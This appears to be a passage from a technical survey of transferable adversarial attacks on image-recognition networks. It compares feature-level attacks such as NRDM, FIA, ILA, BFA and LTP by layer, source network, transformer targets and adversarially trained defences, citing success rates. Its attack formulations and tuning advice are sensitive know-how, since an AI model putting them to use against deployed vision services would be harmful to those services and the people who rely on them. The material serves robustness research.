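In *Attentional Feature Erase*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) explicitly claim that their attack, AFE, works across tasks. They designed it for commercial image-recognition services, which often combine several tasks, so an attack on one task's loss function may leave the others working. AFE lowers the high activations in every intermediate feature map of the backbone. It also computes an attention heatmap for each map and uses the heatmaps to combine the gradients from the different layers.

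AFE chooses which activations to change mainly by their size, as FDA does. In the four-channel example, it would lower the dog's-ear channel from 5 but change the third channel little, because that channel is weak. FIA lowers the third channel because it supports the class. Choosing activations by size, unlike choosing them by a class score, does not depend on a list of classes.

Cheng and colleagues tested AFE on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, COCO and Google's Cloud Vision services, and found it more effective and transferable than the leading earlier attacks. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that flattening only the strongest fifth of the activations harmed detectors much less than flattening the whole map. Lu and colleagues' experiment changed only one layer and could leave the strong activations high, while AFE lowers them throughout the backbone.

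The result supports the claim that suppressing strong features can harm several tasks. It is weaker evidence for importance weighting, because AFE differs from earlier attacks in its objective, the number of layers it attacks and its use of heatmaps.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Cross-Task Attack, also uses attention and, like AFE, was built to transfer between tasks. It trains a generator to shift a model's attention without using ground-truth labels, and they found it effective against classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks. Results for the two methods show that an attack can concentrate on selected parts of an image's representation and still harm other tasks, but they don't establish whether this holds for FIA's class-based weights. A direct test would run FIA and NRDM on the same source model and layer for the same number of steps, then compare how much each harms a detector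 on images containing objects outside the labelled class.

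## Which layer and which source network to attack

A feature attack also depends on the source network and the layer whose features it disrupts. Most attack papers target a layer "near the middle", but that phrase covers very different depths, and the best depth depends on the attacker's goal.

The choice of layer is a trade-off between how well the attack transfers to other networks and how far a small perturbation can move the activations. Different networks tend to share early features, such as edges and colours, but a small perturbation budget can barely move them. An activation in VGG-16's first layer depends on 27 pixel values (a 3 by 3 patch in three colours), while one in conv3-3 depends on 4,800 (a 40 by 40 patch). In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the largest possible shift grows with the number of inputs, so the same ε can move the deeper activation much further.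 Activations near the output move most easily, but they reflect one network's classes and design, so changing them may have little effect on another network.

### Targeted attacks at different depths

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how transfer varies with depth in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. They used a targeted attack called the Feature Distribution Attack, which tries to make the target model output a class the attacker chose. It has the same initials as the 2019 Feature Disruptive Attack but works differently.

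The attacker first trains a small classifier on the feature maps of one layer, leaving the source network unchanged. This classifier estimates the probability that a feature map came from an image of one class, such as "fire truck". To make a photograph of a goose pass for a fire truck, the attacker runs the photograph through the source network up to that layer, feeds the feature map to the fire-truck classifier, and changes the pixels to raise the probability. The attack doesn't use the source network's output. Each combination of layer and class needs its own classifier, so Inkawhich and colleagues ran most of their tests with only ten classes.

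The best version also rewards distance from the clean features, much as NRDM does. With F for the feature map, it maximises

p(chosen class | F(x′)) + η · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

The second term helps considerably even though its weight η is only one millionth. This is probably because the first term's gradient almost vanishes once the small classifier is nearly certain. The attack rescales every gradient before adding it to the momentum, so even a tiny remaining term can then set the direction.

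Inkawhich and colleagues tested this attack at different layers of three ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 16 and ten steps. One was DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They recorded the error rate, which counts any wrong answer, and the targeted success rate, which counts only the chosen class. The table gives the best layer in each source network and the average targeted success rate from that layer on the other two networks. The last two columns compare the attack with the best earlier attack on a single target model, which is ResNet-50 for the first and third rows and DenseNet-121 for the second.

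| Source model | Best layer | Targeted success | Lead in error | Lead in targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 42nd of 58 dense layers | 34% | 14 points | 32 points |
| ResNet-50 | 12th of 16 blocks | 18% | 27 points | 17 points |
| VGG-19 | 14th of 16 convolutional layers | 2.3% | 15 points | 2 points |

Targeted attacks succeeded most often at layers well past the middle of each network, and less often at layers nearer the output. Success varied across layers in the same way for every target model the researchers used, so an attacker can find a good layer by testing on any second network.

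Attacks on the earliest layers in the sweep caused many errors but seldom produced the chosen class. When an image's early features resemble a fire truck's, the target model often misclassifies the image, but the image's features in later layers do not necessarily resemble a fire truck's.

The results held when Inkawhich and colleagues trained small classifiers for all 1,000 classes. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the attack reached 81.7% error and 30.9% targeted success, compared with 45.5% and 2.2% for targeted MI-FGSM. Without the distance term, the attack's rates fell to 64.3% and 18.1%. Replacing that term with one that lowers the probability of the original class gave the highest error, 91.9%, but only 23.4% targeted success.

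They explain the peak as the point where features stop representing the data in general and become specific to one model. To check this, they compared the small classifiers' class probabilities with the source network's own output. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply after the best layer. Some rise towards the output is unavoidable, so only the position of the sharp rise supports their explanation, and they observed it in just three networks.

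A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to label-free attacks. It tested untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, on VGG-19 with budgets of 4 and 8. One version dropped the small classifiers and kept only the distance term, which makes it similar to NRDM. With DenseNet-121 as the source, this label-free version was narrowly the best attack. Averaged over both source networks at ε = 8, the version with both the classifiers and the distance term caused 79% error at its best layer, 27 points more than the best label-based attack. The layers that worked best for targeted attacks also did well here, so the later layers are useful for untargeted attacks too.

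### Attacking several layers at once

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) extended the attack to as many as five layers, starting from the best single layer and repeatedly adding whichever layer helped most. They also tried adding the source model's ordinary classification loss for the chosen class. Each pair in the table gives the error rate and the targeted success rate, in per cent.

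| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 44.7 / 3.0 | 46.2 / 2.3 |
| One layer | 90.3 / 19.4 | 91.8 / 20.4 |
| Three layers | 94.1 / 31.0 | 95.1 / 22.2 |
| Five layers | 94.2 / 38.6 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Five layers and classification loss | 90.9 / 57.9 | 92.2 / 50.1 |

Attacking five layers instead of one roughly doubled targeted success but added only two to four points of error. Naseer and colleagues similarly found that extra layers did little for NRDM except slow it down. NRDM only has to cause a wrong answer, and one well-chosen layer is nearly enough for that. Causing a particular wrong answer takes more information, some of it from late layers. On DenseNet-121, adding the fourth layer, which is in the network's last block, raised targeted success from 22.2% to 43.7%.

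An attacker could instead add more source networks and use only their outputs. In almost all comparisons, this was much less effective than attacking more layers of a single network. The largest gains from extra networks usually came when the new network belonged to the same family as the target model, such as VGG-19 when the target was VGG-16. An attacker who does not know the target's family cannot deliberately choose such a network.

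### Source and target trained on different photographs

The networks in these tests all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which might explain part of the transfer. To test this, Inkawhich and colleagues built two smaller datasets with 15 broad categories each and no photographs in common. Ten categories have the same name in both but different contents. "Bird", for example, includes bramblings and jays in the first dataset, and house finches and robins in the second.

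They then attacked a DenseNet-121 trained on the second dataset, using a ResNet-50 trained on either dataset as the source. The pairs again give error and targeted success.

| Attack | Source trained on the same photographs | Source trained on different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 33.5 / 21.4 | 37.8 / 11.7 |
| One layer | 70.9 / 60.8 | 67.7 / 45.8 |
| Five layers and classification loss | 81.8 / 78.5 | 77.0 / 63.1 |

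Changing the photographs reduced the strongest attack's targeted success by 15 points, but reduced the error it caused by only 5. Shared training images therefore explain little of the general harm, at least between these two convolutional networks. The test controls less well for shared classes, because every attacked image and every target class came from the ten categories the datasets share. Both datasets are also subsets of ImageNet, so they contain similar kinds of photographs.

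In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested source and target networks that had no classes in common. Their attack first finds which source classes correspond most closely to which target classes, then uses those source classes as stand-ins. They found that targeted transfer was still possible across varying degrees of similarity between the two sets of classes.

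Another test in the multi-layer paper shows that the output layer is a poor guide when the source and target models have different classes. The source was a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the target was the 15-category DenseNet. The five-layer attack reached 59.2% error and 45.5% targeted success. Adding the classification loss, which had improved targeted success between two 1,000-class models, lowered these rates to 48.8% and 36.3%.

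The best single layer to attack also depended on the source network's training data. It was the 14th of 16 blocks in the ResNet-50 trained on 15 categories, but the 12th in the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. An attacker who retrains a source network may therefore need to search for the best layer again.

### Middle layers and other tasks

Lu and colleagues applied dispersion reduction (DR) to different layers of VGG-16 and tested the attacks on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3 and FCN. Attacks on the middle layers lowered the scores most. They also reduced the standard deviation of the attacked feature map most, which only partly fits the trade-off. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pixel budget limits the reduction in early layers, while the standard deviation in late layers is already too small to fall much further. The late-layer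 limit is specific to DR, because an attack that maximises distance is not limited by a small initial standard deviation.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* compared layers by running NAA on Inception-v3 and testing the attacks on that model and other classifiers. Attacks on deep layers had the highest success on Inception-v3 itself, but attacks on middle layers had the highest success on the other models, which is consistent with overfitting to the source. The paper says shallow layers work poorly because they have little influence on the output, not because of the budget. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because attacks on shallow layers would fail under either one.

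The layers that these papers call "middle" are often quite early:

| Attack | Source model | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| NRDM and DR | VGG-16 | 7th of 13 convolutional layers |
| DR and NAA | ResNet-152 | 11th of 50 blocks |
| NAA | Inception-v3 | 1st of 11 Inception blocks |
| Feature Distribution Attack | ResNet-50 | 12th of 16 blocks |

The attacks in the first three rows aim to cause any harm, and the one in the last row is targeted. In ResNet-152, DR and NAA use the end of the second of four block groups. The ResNet-50 sweep began in the same group, so its "early" layers correspond roughly to the "middle" layers of the other attacks. Attacking those early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the answer the attacker chose.

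A good layer for fooling classifiers is probably also a good layer for harming other tasks. DR was tuned on detectors and segmentation networks, but it uses the same VGG-16 layer as NRDM and the same ResNet-152 layer as NAA. In Inception-v3, DR and NAA use the same stage of the network. However, researchers often adopt layers from earlier papers, which weakens this evidence, and none of these sweeps tested one attack at every depth on both classifiers and detectors. Such a test could find a difference, because a detector has to locate objects as well as name them, and late layers keep less detail about position.

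### Refining an existing attack at a chosen layer

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from an image that another attack has already perturbed. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, reasoned that such an image points in a useful direction even if it transfers poorly. Within a fixed pixel budget, the attacker cannot make the pixel change larger, but can often make its effect on a middle layer larger. The attack has three steps:

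1. Run an ordinary attack, such as MI-FGSM, and record how it changes the feature map of the chosen layer. Call this change d, the guide.
2. Return to the clean image.
3. Change the pixels, within the budget, to maximise d · (F(x′) − F(x)).

The dot product in the last step is large when the new feature change is large and points the same way as the guide. In the four-channel example, suppose the first attack changes the clean activations (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5) to (4, 1.5, 0.5, 2), so the guide is d = (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Repeating that change scores 1.5, and a change three times as large in the same direction scores 4.5. Raising the dog's-ear channel from 5 to 8 scores −3, although it would increase NRDM's objective. ILA therefore gets its direction from the first attack. It needs no label itself, but the full procedure needs one if the first attack does.

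Huang and colleagues tested ILA on classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images, using the same total number of steps as the ordinary attack. With ResNet-18 as the source, 20 steps of MI-FGSM reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 45.1%, while ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten of ILA reduced it to 37.7%.

The ILA paper also proposed a rule for choosing the layer using only the source network. The attacker runs ILA at each candidate layer and measures, at every depth of the network, the ratio of the resulting feature change to the change from the first attack. The attacker then picks the latest candidate layer for which this ratio has a clear peak.

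For three of the four source networks, the rule picked the layer that transferred best. On GoogLeNet it picked a different layer. Attacking that layer reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 points less than attacking the best one when MI-FGSM generated the guide, but by up to 7.3 points less with another starting attack. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for DR, attacking the layer whose standard deviation falls most. Neither method requires access to the target model.

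Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in the last layers to the shape of the source model's decision boundary. Later in the network, the guide lies closer to a direction that fools many models at once, which helps transfer. But the last layer's boundary is exactly flat, and the combined boundary of many different networks probably is not. To test this, they added three layers to the end of ResNet-18, with and without nonlinear steps between them. Transfer fell less steeply in the version with nonlinear steps, as it should if their explanation is right.

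Later attacks keep the guide but change how they use it. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) combines feature changes from a range of perturbations instead of relying on one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the final feature change inevitably drifts away from the guide. Their method searches for a good direction and a large change in a single stage.

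### VGG as a source network

Naseer and colleagues chose VGG-16 partly because an earlier study had found that perturbations computed on VGG networks transfer well. Their own tests supported this even for MI-FGSM, a label-based attack. Inception-v4 classified 18.7% of the attacked images correctly when the source was VGG-16, compared with 42% to 50% for three other sources. They also claimed that Inception and ResNet models do not allow enough distortion for NRDM, but gave no figures. In later reruns, NRDM did transfer from both kinds of network, which contradicts the strongest reading of this claim.

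Lu and colleagues' results also favour VGG-16 as the source network for harming other tasks. DR lowered the five detectors' mAP, averaged over COCO and VOC images, to 9.8 with VGG-16 as the source, 11.1 with ResNet-152 and 17.5 with Inception-v3. The two segmentation networks' average mIoU was 16.6, 20.9 and 22.6, respectively. Only the VGG-16 and ResNet-152 results are directly comparable, because the Inception-v3 images were larger. In the small test on Google's text-recognition service, the service correctly recognised 4.1% of words when the source was VGG-16 and 9.5% when it was ResNet-152.

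*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes LTA, a label-based attack rather than a feature attack. LTA converts a photograph into the compressed code used by the image generator Stable Diffusion, changes the code to raise a classifier's loss, and converts it back into pixels. Its average success rate over nine target models was 98.4% with VGG-16 as the source, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 89.9% with ResNet-50. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 works better as a source because its features are simpler and more generic.

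LTA's high rates are not directly comparable with those of attacks that obey a strict budget, because LTA penalises changes above ε = 16 but does not forbid them. With ResNet-50 as the source, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value, more than the budget allows for any pixel. Some of that change comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, which alters it even without an attack.

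The results for feature attacks in the same experiment are mixed. The table shows success rates for LTA and three feature attacks, including Liu and colleagues' P2FA. The first three numeric columns are averages over MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, convolutional networks from outside the source models' families. The last three are averages over all nine targets.

| Attack | ResNet-50, two targets | ResNet-152, two targets | VGG-16, two targets | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-152, all | VGG-16, all |
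|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 87.2 | 87.9 | 99.2 | 89.9 | 92.4 | 98.4 |
| P2FA | 90.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 67.5 |
| BFA | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 78.9 |
| MFAA | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 65.4 |

How well VGG-16 works as a source depends on both the attack and the target. Over all nine targets, it was the worst source for each of the three feature attacks, but two of those targets are ResNets, which favours the ResNet sources, and four are transformers. On the two unrelated convolutional networks, VGG-16 was the best source for BFA and MFAA and the worst for P2FA.

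The difference in goals explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the 2.3% targeted success that Inkawhich and colleagues obtained from VGG-19. Their attack on VGG-19 rarely produced the chosen class, but it still caused 15 points more error on ResNet-50 than the best earlier attack.

Differences in class separability may explain this. They measured separability by counting how many small steps it takes to push an image's features into the region of another class, then subtracting the steps needed to reach a confident region of its own class. The difference was much smaller in VGG-19 than in the other two networks, so its classes overlap more. Overlap makes it harder to target one class, but it doesn't necessarily protect the features from general damage. If VGG features are generic, as Shaar and colleagues suggest, attacking them could work well for causing general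 damage but poorly for forcing a chosen answer.

The VGG-19 sweep also left out the first eight convolutional layers because earlier work had found that perturbing them had little effect on classification. Those layers include the whole third block, where NRDM and DR had the most success attacking the closely related VGG-16. For an attacker who wants to harm an unknown task rather than force a particular label, the results from VGG-16's third block are more relevant than the sweep.

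## Convolutional-network attacks tested on transformers and adversarially trained models

Most of the target models so far are convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs. A feature attack that damages something vision networks have in common should also harm transformers, which process images differently, and networks trained to resist perturbations. Tests on both are less favourable to feature attacks than the earlier results. The best perturbations computed on a ResNet's features fool a plain vision transformer about half the time, but some label-based attacks do considerably better. An adversarially trained network resists most attacks of either type.

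### One setting for more than a hundred attacks

The broadest test is a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They sorted more than a hundred attacks by whether they change the update rule, the input image, the objective, the source network, or the number of source networks, or use a trained generator. Most feature attacks change the objective.

Unless stated otherwise, the attacks use a ResNet-50 classifier as the source model, with ε = 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. The images are the 1,000 competition photographs that many earlier papers used, reduced from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224.

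The experiments test each attack on 13 models. Four are convolutional networks (the ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3), five are defended models, and four are transformers. The transformers differ in how much they use ideas from convolutional networks. The plain ViT relates every patch to every other patch from its first layer. PiT shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, as a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers. Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers.

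A shared setting matters because comparisons in individual papers are often unreliable. VMI-FGSM, a label-based attack from 2021 that uses nearby images to steady each gradient, averages 52.7% over the 13 models. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues found similar cases in other groups and attributed them to papers that left out strong baselines.

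The benchmark's success rate includes clean errors, which are images the model misclassifies even without an attack. These are a small problem on the plain ViT, where the clean error rate is probably no higher than the 7.5% success rate of the weak I-FGSM attack. Still, clean errors could account for up to half of a 15% success rate.

### From a ResNet to a transformer

The table gives success rates for MI-FGSM and six attacks on internal features. The first numeric column averages the rates on the three convolutional targets other than the source model.

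| Attack | Convolutional networks | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| ILA | 55.6 | 12.8 | 23.5 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 19.5 | 29.6 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
| RPA | 82.7 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 43.7 | 64.9 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 |

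ILA and FIA beat MI-FGSM on the convolutional networks but do slightly worse than it on the plain ViT. All three attacks have little effect on the ViT after accounting for its errors on clean images. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, a successor to ILA, does even worse, at 8.3%.

The later attacks transfer much better. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), the 2024 method that weights features using an ordinary attack's intermediate images, succeeds four times as often as FIA on the plain ViT. Unlike FIA, BFA treats positive and negative weights differently in its objective.

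FIA's low score should be read with some caution. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, perturbations computed on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 57.2% of images with MI-FGSM and 85.3% with FIA, a lead of 28 points. In the benchmark, which used ResNet-50 as the source, FIA led by less than 3 points on Inception-v3, with 40.2% against 37.4% for MI-FGSM. The two experiments used different source models and image sizes, but MI-FGSM's success rate was far closer across them than FIA's.

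The comparison with RPA also suggests that the benchmark may understate how well FIA works. RPA differs from FIA mainly in masking patches instead of single pixels. When Luo and colleagues ran both attacks on ResNet-152, the average success rates were within two points of each other, but in the benchmark they are 24 points apart on convolutional networks. Patch masks are unlikely to account for all of that gap. An unsuitable layer or another setting may have weakened the benchmark's FIA runs, and perhaps its NAA runs too, since NAA fooled even its own source model on only 84.7% of images. The low scores for FIA and NAA on the ViT are therefore weak evidence about what importance weighting can achieve.

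Shaar and colleagues' results give some support to the benchmark's numbers for BFA and P2FA. They also computed both attacks on a ResNet-50, and their average rates on MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3 are within a point of the benchmark's. Such close agreement may mean that the two studies used the same code, in which case it confirms the numbers but not the choice of settings.

The plain ViT is the hardest of the four transformers to fool for every attack in the table. Visformer and Swin are much easier, and P2FA and BFA both fool Visformer slightly more often than Inception-v3, a convolutional network. Success on an unnamed transformer is therefore weak evidence of cross-architecture transfer. Differences in clean accuracy or training could explain part of the gap between the ViT and the others, and the benchmark does not separate these from the effect of architecture.

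NRDM, the Feature Disruptive Attack and dispersion reduction do not appear in the benchmark's table of changed objectives. Most of the attacks listed there use the class label, the source model's output or a starting perturbation that required one of these. The benchmark therefore measures how effectively refined feature attacks transfer from a ResNet to a transformer, but gives no direct score for the three attacks with the broadest claims to task-agnosticity.

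### The same transfer without a feature objective

The shared-feature hypothesis suggests a stricter test than comparing raw scores. If feature attacks exploit a weakness that different architectures share, they should lose less strength on transformers than label-based attacks that work equally well on convolutional networks.

The table pairs four benchmark attacks that keep an ordinary label loss with feature attacks that have similar averages on the three convolutional targets. GRA averages gradients from several points near the current image. STM mixes the image with restyled copies of itself before computing the gradient. MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high even when the image changes slightly. OPS averages over a variety of transformations and random perturbations. The table includes LTP, a generator-based attack.

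| Feature attack | Convolutional networks | ViT | Label-based attack | Convolutional networks | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA | 82.7 | 35.9 | GRA | 83.3 | 46.3 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 52.7 | STM | 89.1 | 56.7 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 43.7 | MEF | 93.6 | 68.4 |
| LTP | 99.0 | 53.5 | OPS | 98.7 | 90.6 |

In every pair, the label-based attack is stronger on the ViT. SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, is an exception to this pattern, averaging 90.0% on the convolutional networks and 50.0% on the ViT, a little below BFA. The last pair also exaggerates the contrast, because two attacks that both score about 99% on the easy targets may differ greatly in strength. Still, the benchmark gives no evidence that attacking features helps a perturbation transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer more than attacking the output does.

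Changing the source network can also work better than changing the objective. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) first fine-tunes the source classifier to bring its gradients closer to the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class in the real data. An attack on the fine-tuned classifier depends less on the particular weights of one network. DRA averages 96.5% on the three convolutional networks and reaches 75.3% on the plain ViT, 23 points more than BFA.

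Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between groups, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. For example, in the FIA paper, adding PIDIM's image transformations and pixel rule raised FIA's success rate against ResNet-50 from 70.4% to 79.7%, with Inception-v3 as the source model. An attacker could likewise compute BFA on a network that DRA had fine-tuned. The benchmark did not test such combinations, so it cannot show whether a feature objective would improve the strongest label-based methods.

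### A generator trained on plain feature distance

The benchmark does not include NRDM. The closest attack it tests is LTP ("Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations"), which maximises the same feature distance and also needs no label. LTP trains a generator network on a large set of photographs instead of searching separately for each image. The attacker then needs only one pass through the generator for each new image, and clips the output to the budget.

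LTP averages 75.1% over the 13 models, the highest of the seven generator-based attacks, and BFA averages about 71%. LTP and BFA score almost the same on the plain ViT (53.5% and 52.7%), but LTP scores much higher on Visformer (98.4% to 85.8%) and Swin (94.1% to 82.3%).

LTP's results count against the argument that plain feature distance transfers poorly because it disturbs features indiscriminately. LTP does not weight features by importance, yet it did better than every importance-weighted attack in the benchmark on most of the undefended targets. One likely reason is that a generator has to produce perturbations that work across many thousands of photographs, so it cannot exploit a flaw that the source model shows on only one image, whereas a separate search for each image can. Averaging gradients over masked copies may give FIA and its successors a weaker version of the same benefit.

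However, the benchmark does not name the source model for its generator-based attacks. The general default is ResNet-50, but the scores suggest that it does not apply to the whole table. GE-ADVGAN, for example, fools VGG-16 on 90.1% of images and ResNet-50 on only 68.1%, which would be strange if ResNet-50 were its source. LTP's scores, 99.6% on ResNet-50 and 99.8% on VGG-16, are too close to indicate its source. If LTP's generator was trained against VGG-16, part of its lead over BFA could come from the source network. LTP also had a training stage that the ten-step attacks lacked.

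### Hidden differences between test conditions

Attack comparisons are unfair partly because of details that papers rarely mention, and Wang and colleagues point to the file format as one. Attacks compute pixel values as fractions, but image files store whole numbers, so saving an image can remove part of a finely tuned perturbation. The researchers recommend saving every attacked image as an ordinary file before testing it.

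Results also vary with the pretrained weights. The newer ResNet weights in the torchvision software library were trained with stronger image augmentation and are more robust than the older ones, so two papers can both report results for "ResNet-50" but use networks that differ in robustness. The benchmark recommends the newer weights.

The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. MI-FGSM needs ten gradients for a ten-step attack. FIA needs about 40, because it computes 30 more on masked copies before it starts. Many recent attacks evaluate several altered copies at every step, and Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report the computation this requires. The extra computation does not matter to an attacker with unlimited time, but it matters for claims about objectives, since a label-based attack might also improve with four times as many gradients.

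*TransferBench* argues that earlier evaluations of a related class of attacks were systematically biased towards optimistic scenarios. These attacks combine several source models and then refine the perturbation with a few queries to the target. According to the paper, the evaluations did not examine how the choice of source models affects transfer, how the attacks perform against robust targets, or whether the queries were necessary. The point about queries does not apply to the feature attacks described here, which never query the target, but the other two points do. The 2026 benchmark computes most of its attacks on a single ResNet-50, although changing the source network can reverse the ranking of the attacks. The papers on feature attacks also tested few robust targets, mostly of a type that is comparatively easy to fool.

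### What the model trained on

The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on where the perturbed images come from. Some early models were trained on their own single-step adversarial images. Such a model can learn to distort its gradient near the clean image, which makes the single-step attack on it fail without making it robust to other perturbations.

Ensemble adversarial training tries to avoid this by adding perturbed images computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The model cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient. It learns to resist perturbations that transfer from particular networks with particular attacks, but it may or may not resist an unfamiliar attack.

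Madry and colleagues trained instead on the model's own worst cases. For a model with weights θ, their method solves

min over θ of the average of max J(x + δ, y; θ)

The inner maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget, and the average is over the training images. In practice, the trainer runs a multi-step attack against the current model, updates the weights on the resulting images, and repeats, so the perturbations keep targeting the model's current weaknesses.

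Adversarial training with multi-step attacks takes a lot of compute because every training step contains a complete attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, 2020) showed that a single FGSM step can replace the multi-step attack if it starts from a random point within the budget. The resulting model was about as robust as one trained on multi-step attacks. On ImageNet, 12 hours of training produced a model that correctly classified 43% of images under direct attack at ε = 2.

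### NRDM against the different kinds of training

Naseer and colleagues tested NRDM on models trained in all three ways. The table shows the percentage of competition photographs that three ImageNet models still classified correctly, with VGG-16 as the source model and ε = 16.

| Target model | Training images added | Clean | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Its own single-step attacks | 94.3 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
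| Inception-v3 | Attacks on other networks | 90.2 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Attacks on other networks | 96.9 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

NRDM is the strongest of the three attacks on the model trained on its own single-step adversarial images, but the weakest on both ensemble-trained models, where DIM lowers accuracy by about 20 points more. Without adversarial training, NRDM reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 5.1%. Ensemble training therefore restored almost half of the model's accuracy under NRDM, but only about 19 points under DIM.

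Naseer and colleagues suggest that MI-FGSM and DIM do better here because they use information about the decision boundary, which NRDM does not. Another possible explanation is that NRDM relies more on fine pixel patterns, as their smoothing tests suggested, and that training on many perturbed images makes a model less sensitive to such patterns.

The results for TAP, which adds a feature distance to a label loss, show that a feature term can help against an ensemble-trained model, but not reliably. With Inception-v3 as the source, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 kept 68.8% accuracy under TAP and 86.3% under DIM. With the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, the same ensemble-trained model kept 87.8% under TAP but only 73.5% under DIM.

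Adversarial training was a much more effective defense. Naseer and colleagues tested it only on small images, using models that Madry and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, NRDM reduced the accuracy of Madry's model from 87.62% to 86.99%. The same perturbed images reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet from 80.56% to 23.98%.

MI-FGSM did only slightly better, lowering accuracy by 1.9 points to 85.71%. On MNIST, the perturbation budget was 76.5 out of 255, large enough to be plainly visible, yet the accuracy of Madry's model fell only from 98.40% to 97.56% under NRDM and to 95.96% under MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM, the label-based attack, did about three times as much harm as NRDM in both tests, but both attacks had very little effect.

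These results limit the shared-feature hypothesis. Madry's CIFAR-10 model and the source model are both convolutional networks that do the same task, but NRDM did not harm Madry's model as much as it harmed the ordinary ResNet. Sharing a task and a broad type of architecture is therefore not enough for a feature attack to transfer, and the way a network learns its features seems to matter at least as much. However, the networks were small, and the source model was a simple classifier with no adversarial training.

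### FIA's reported gain on defences

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reports a 12.8-point gain on defended models, based on tests on five versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Two were trained on single-step attacks against themselves, and three had ensemble adversarial training. None was trained on worst-case attacks against itself, as Madry and colleagues proposed.

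The 12.8 figure also appears to include more than FIA itself. The paper tested FIA alone and combined with PITIDIM, a label-based attack that adds TI-DIM's smoothed gradient to PIDIM. The table averages the published success rates over the five defended models. The best earlier attack is PITIDIM in the first three rows and DIM in the last.

| Source model | Best earlier attack | FIA alone | FIA with PITIDIM |
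|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 39.5 | 43.8 | 60.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 54.4 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| VGG-16 | 64.8 | 83.3 | 74.1 |

Taking the better of the two FIA columns for each source model gives a mean gain of 12.8 points, which matches the reported figure. FIA alone gains 5.7 points on average, and most of that comes from VGG-16. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, FIA alone does worse than the best label-based attack.

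The settings gave FIA a further small advantage. It masked 10% of the pixels in this test instead of the usual 30%, because the lower rate worked better against defended models in the paper's experiments. To choose this setting, an attacker would have to know or guess that the target was adversarially trained.

Class information seems to help against ensemble training. Using the same VGG-16 layer and ε = 16, FIA fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on 70.8% of images, while the corresponding model in Naseer and colleagues' experiment misclassified only 24.7% under NRDM. The two papers used different numbers and sizes of steps, but this gap is far larger than the one between their MI-FGSM results (45.0% and 35.8%). The comparison fits the suggestion that NRDM is weaker because it ignores the decision boundary. The FIA paper did not report results for NRDM or the Feature Disruptive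 Attack on the defended models, citing the two attacks' bad performance.

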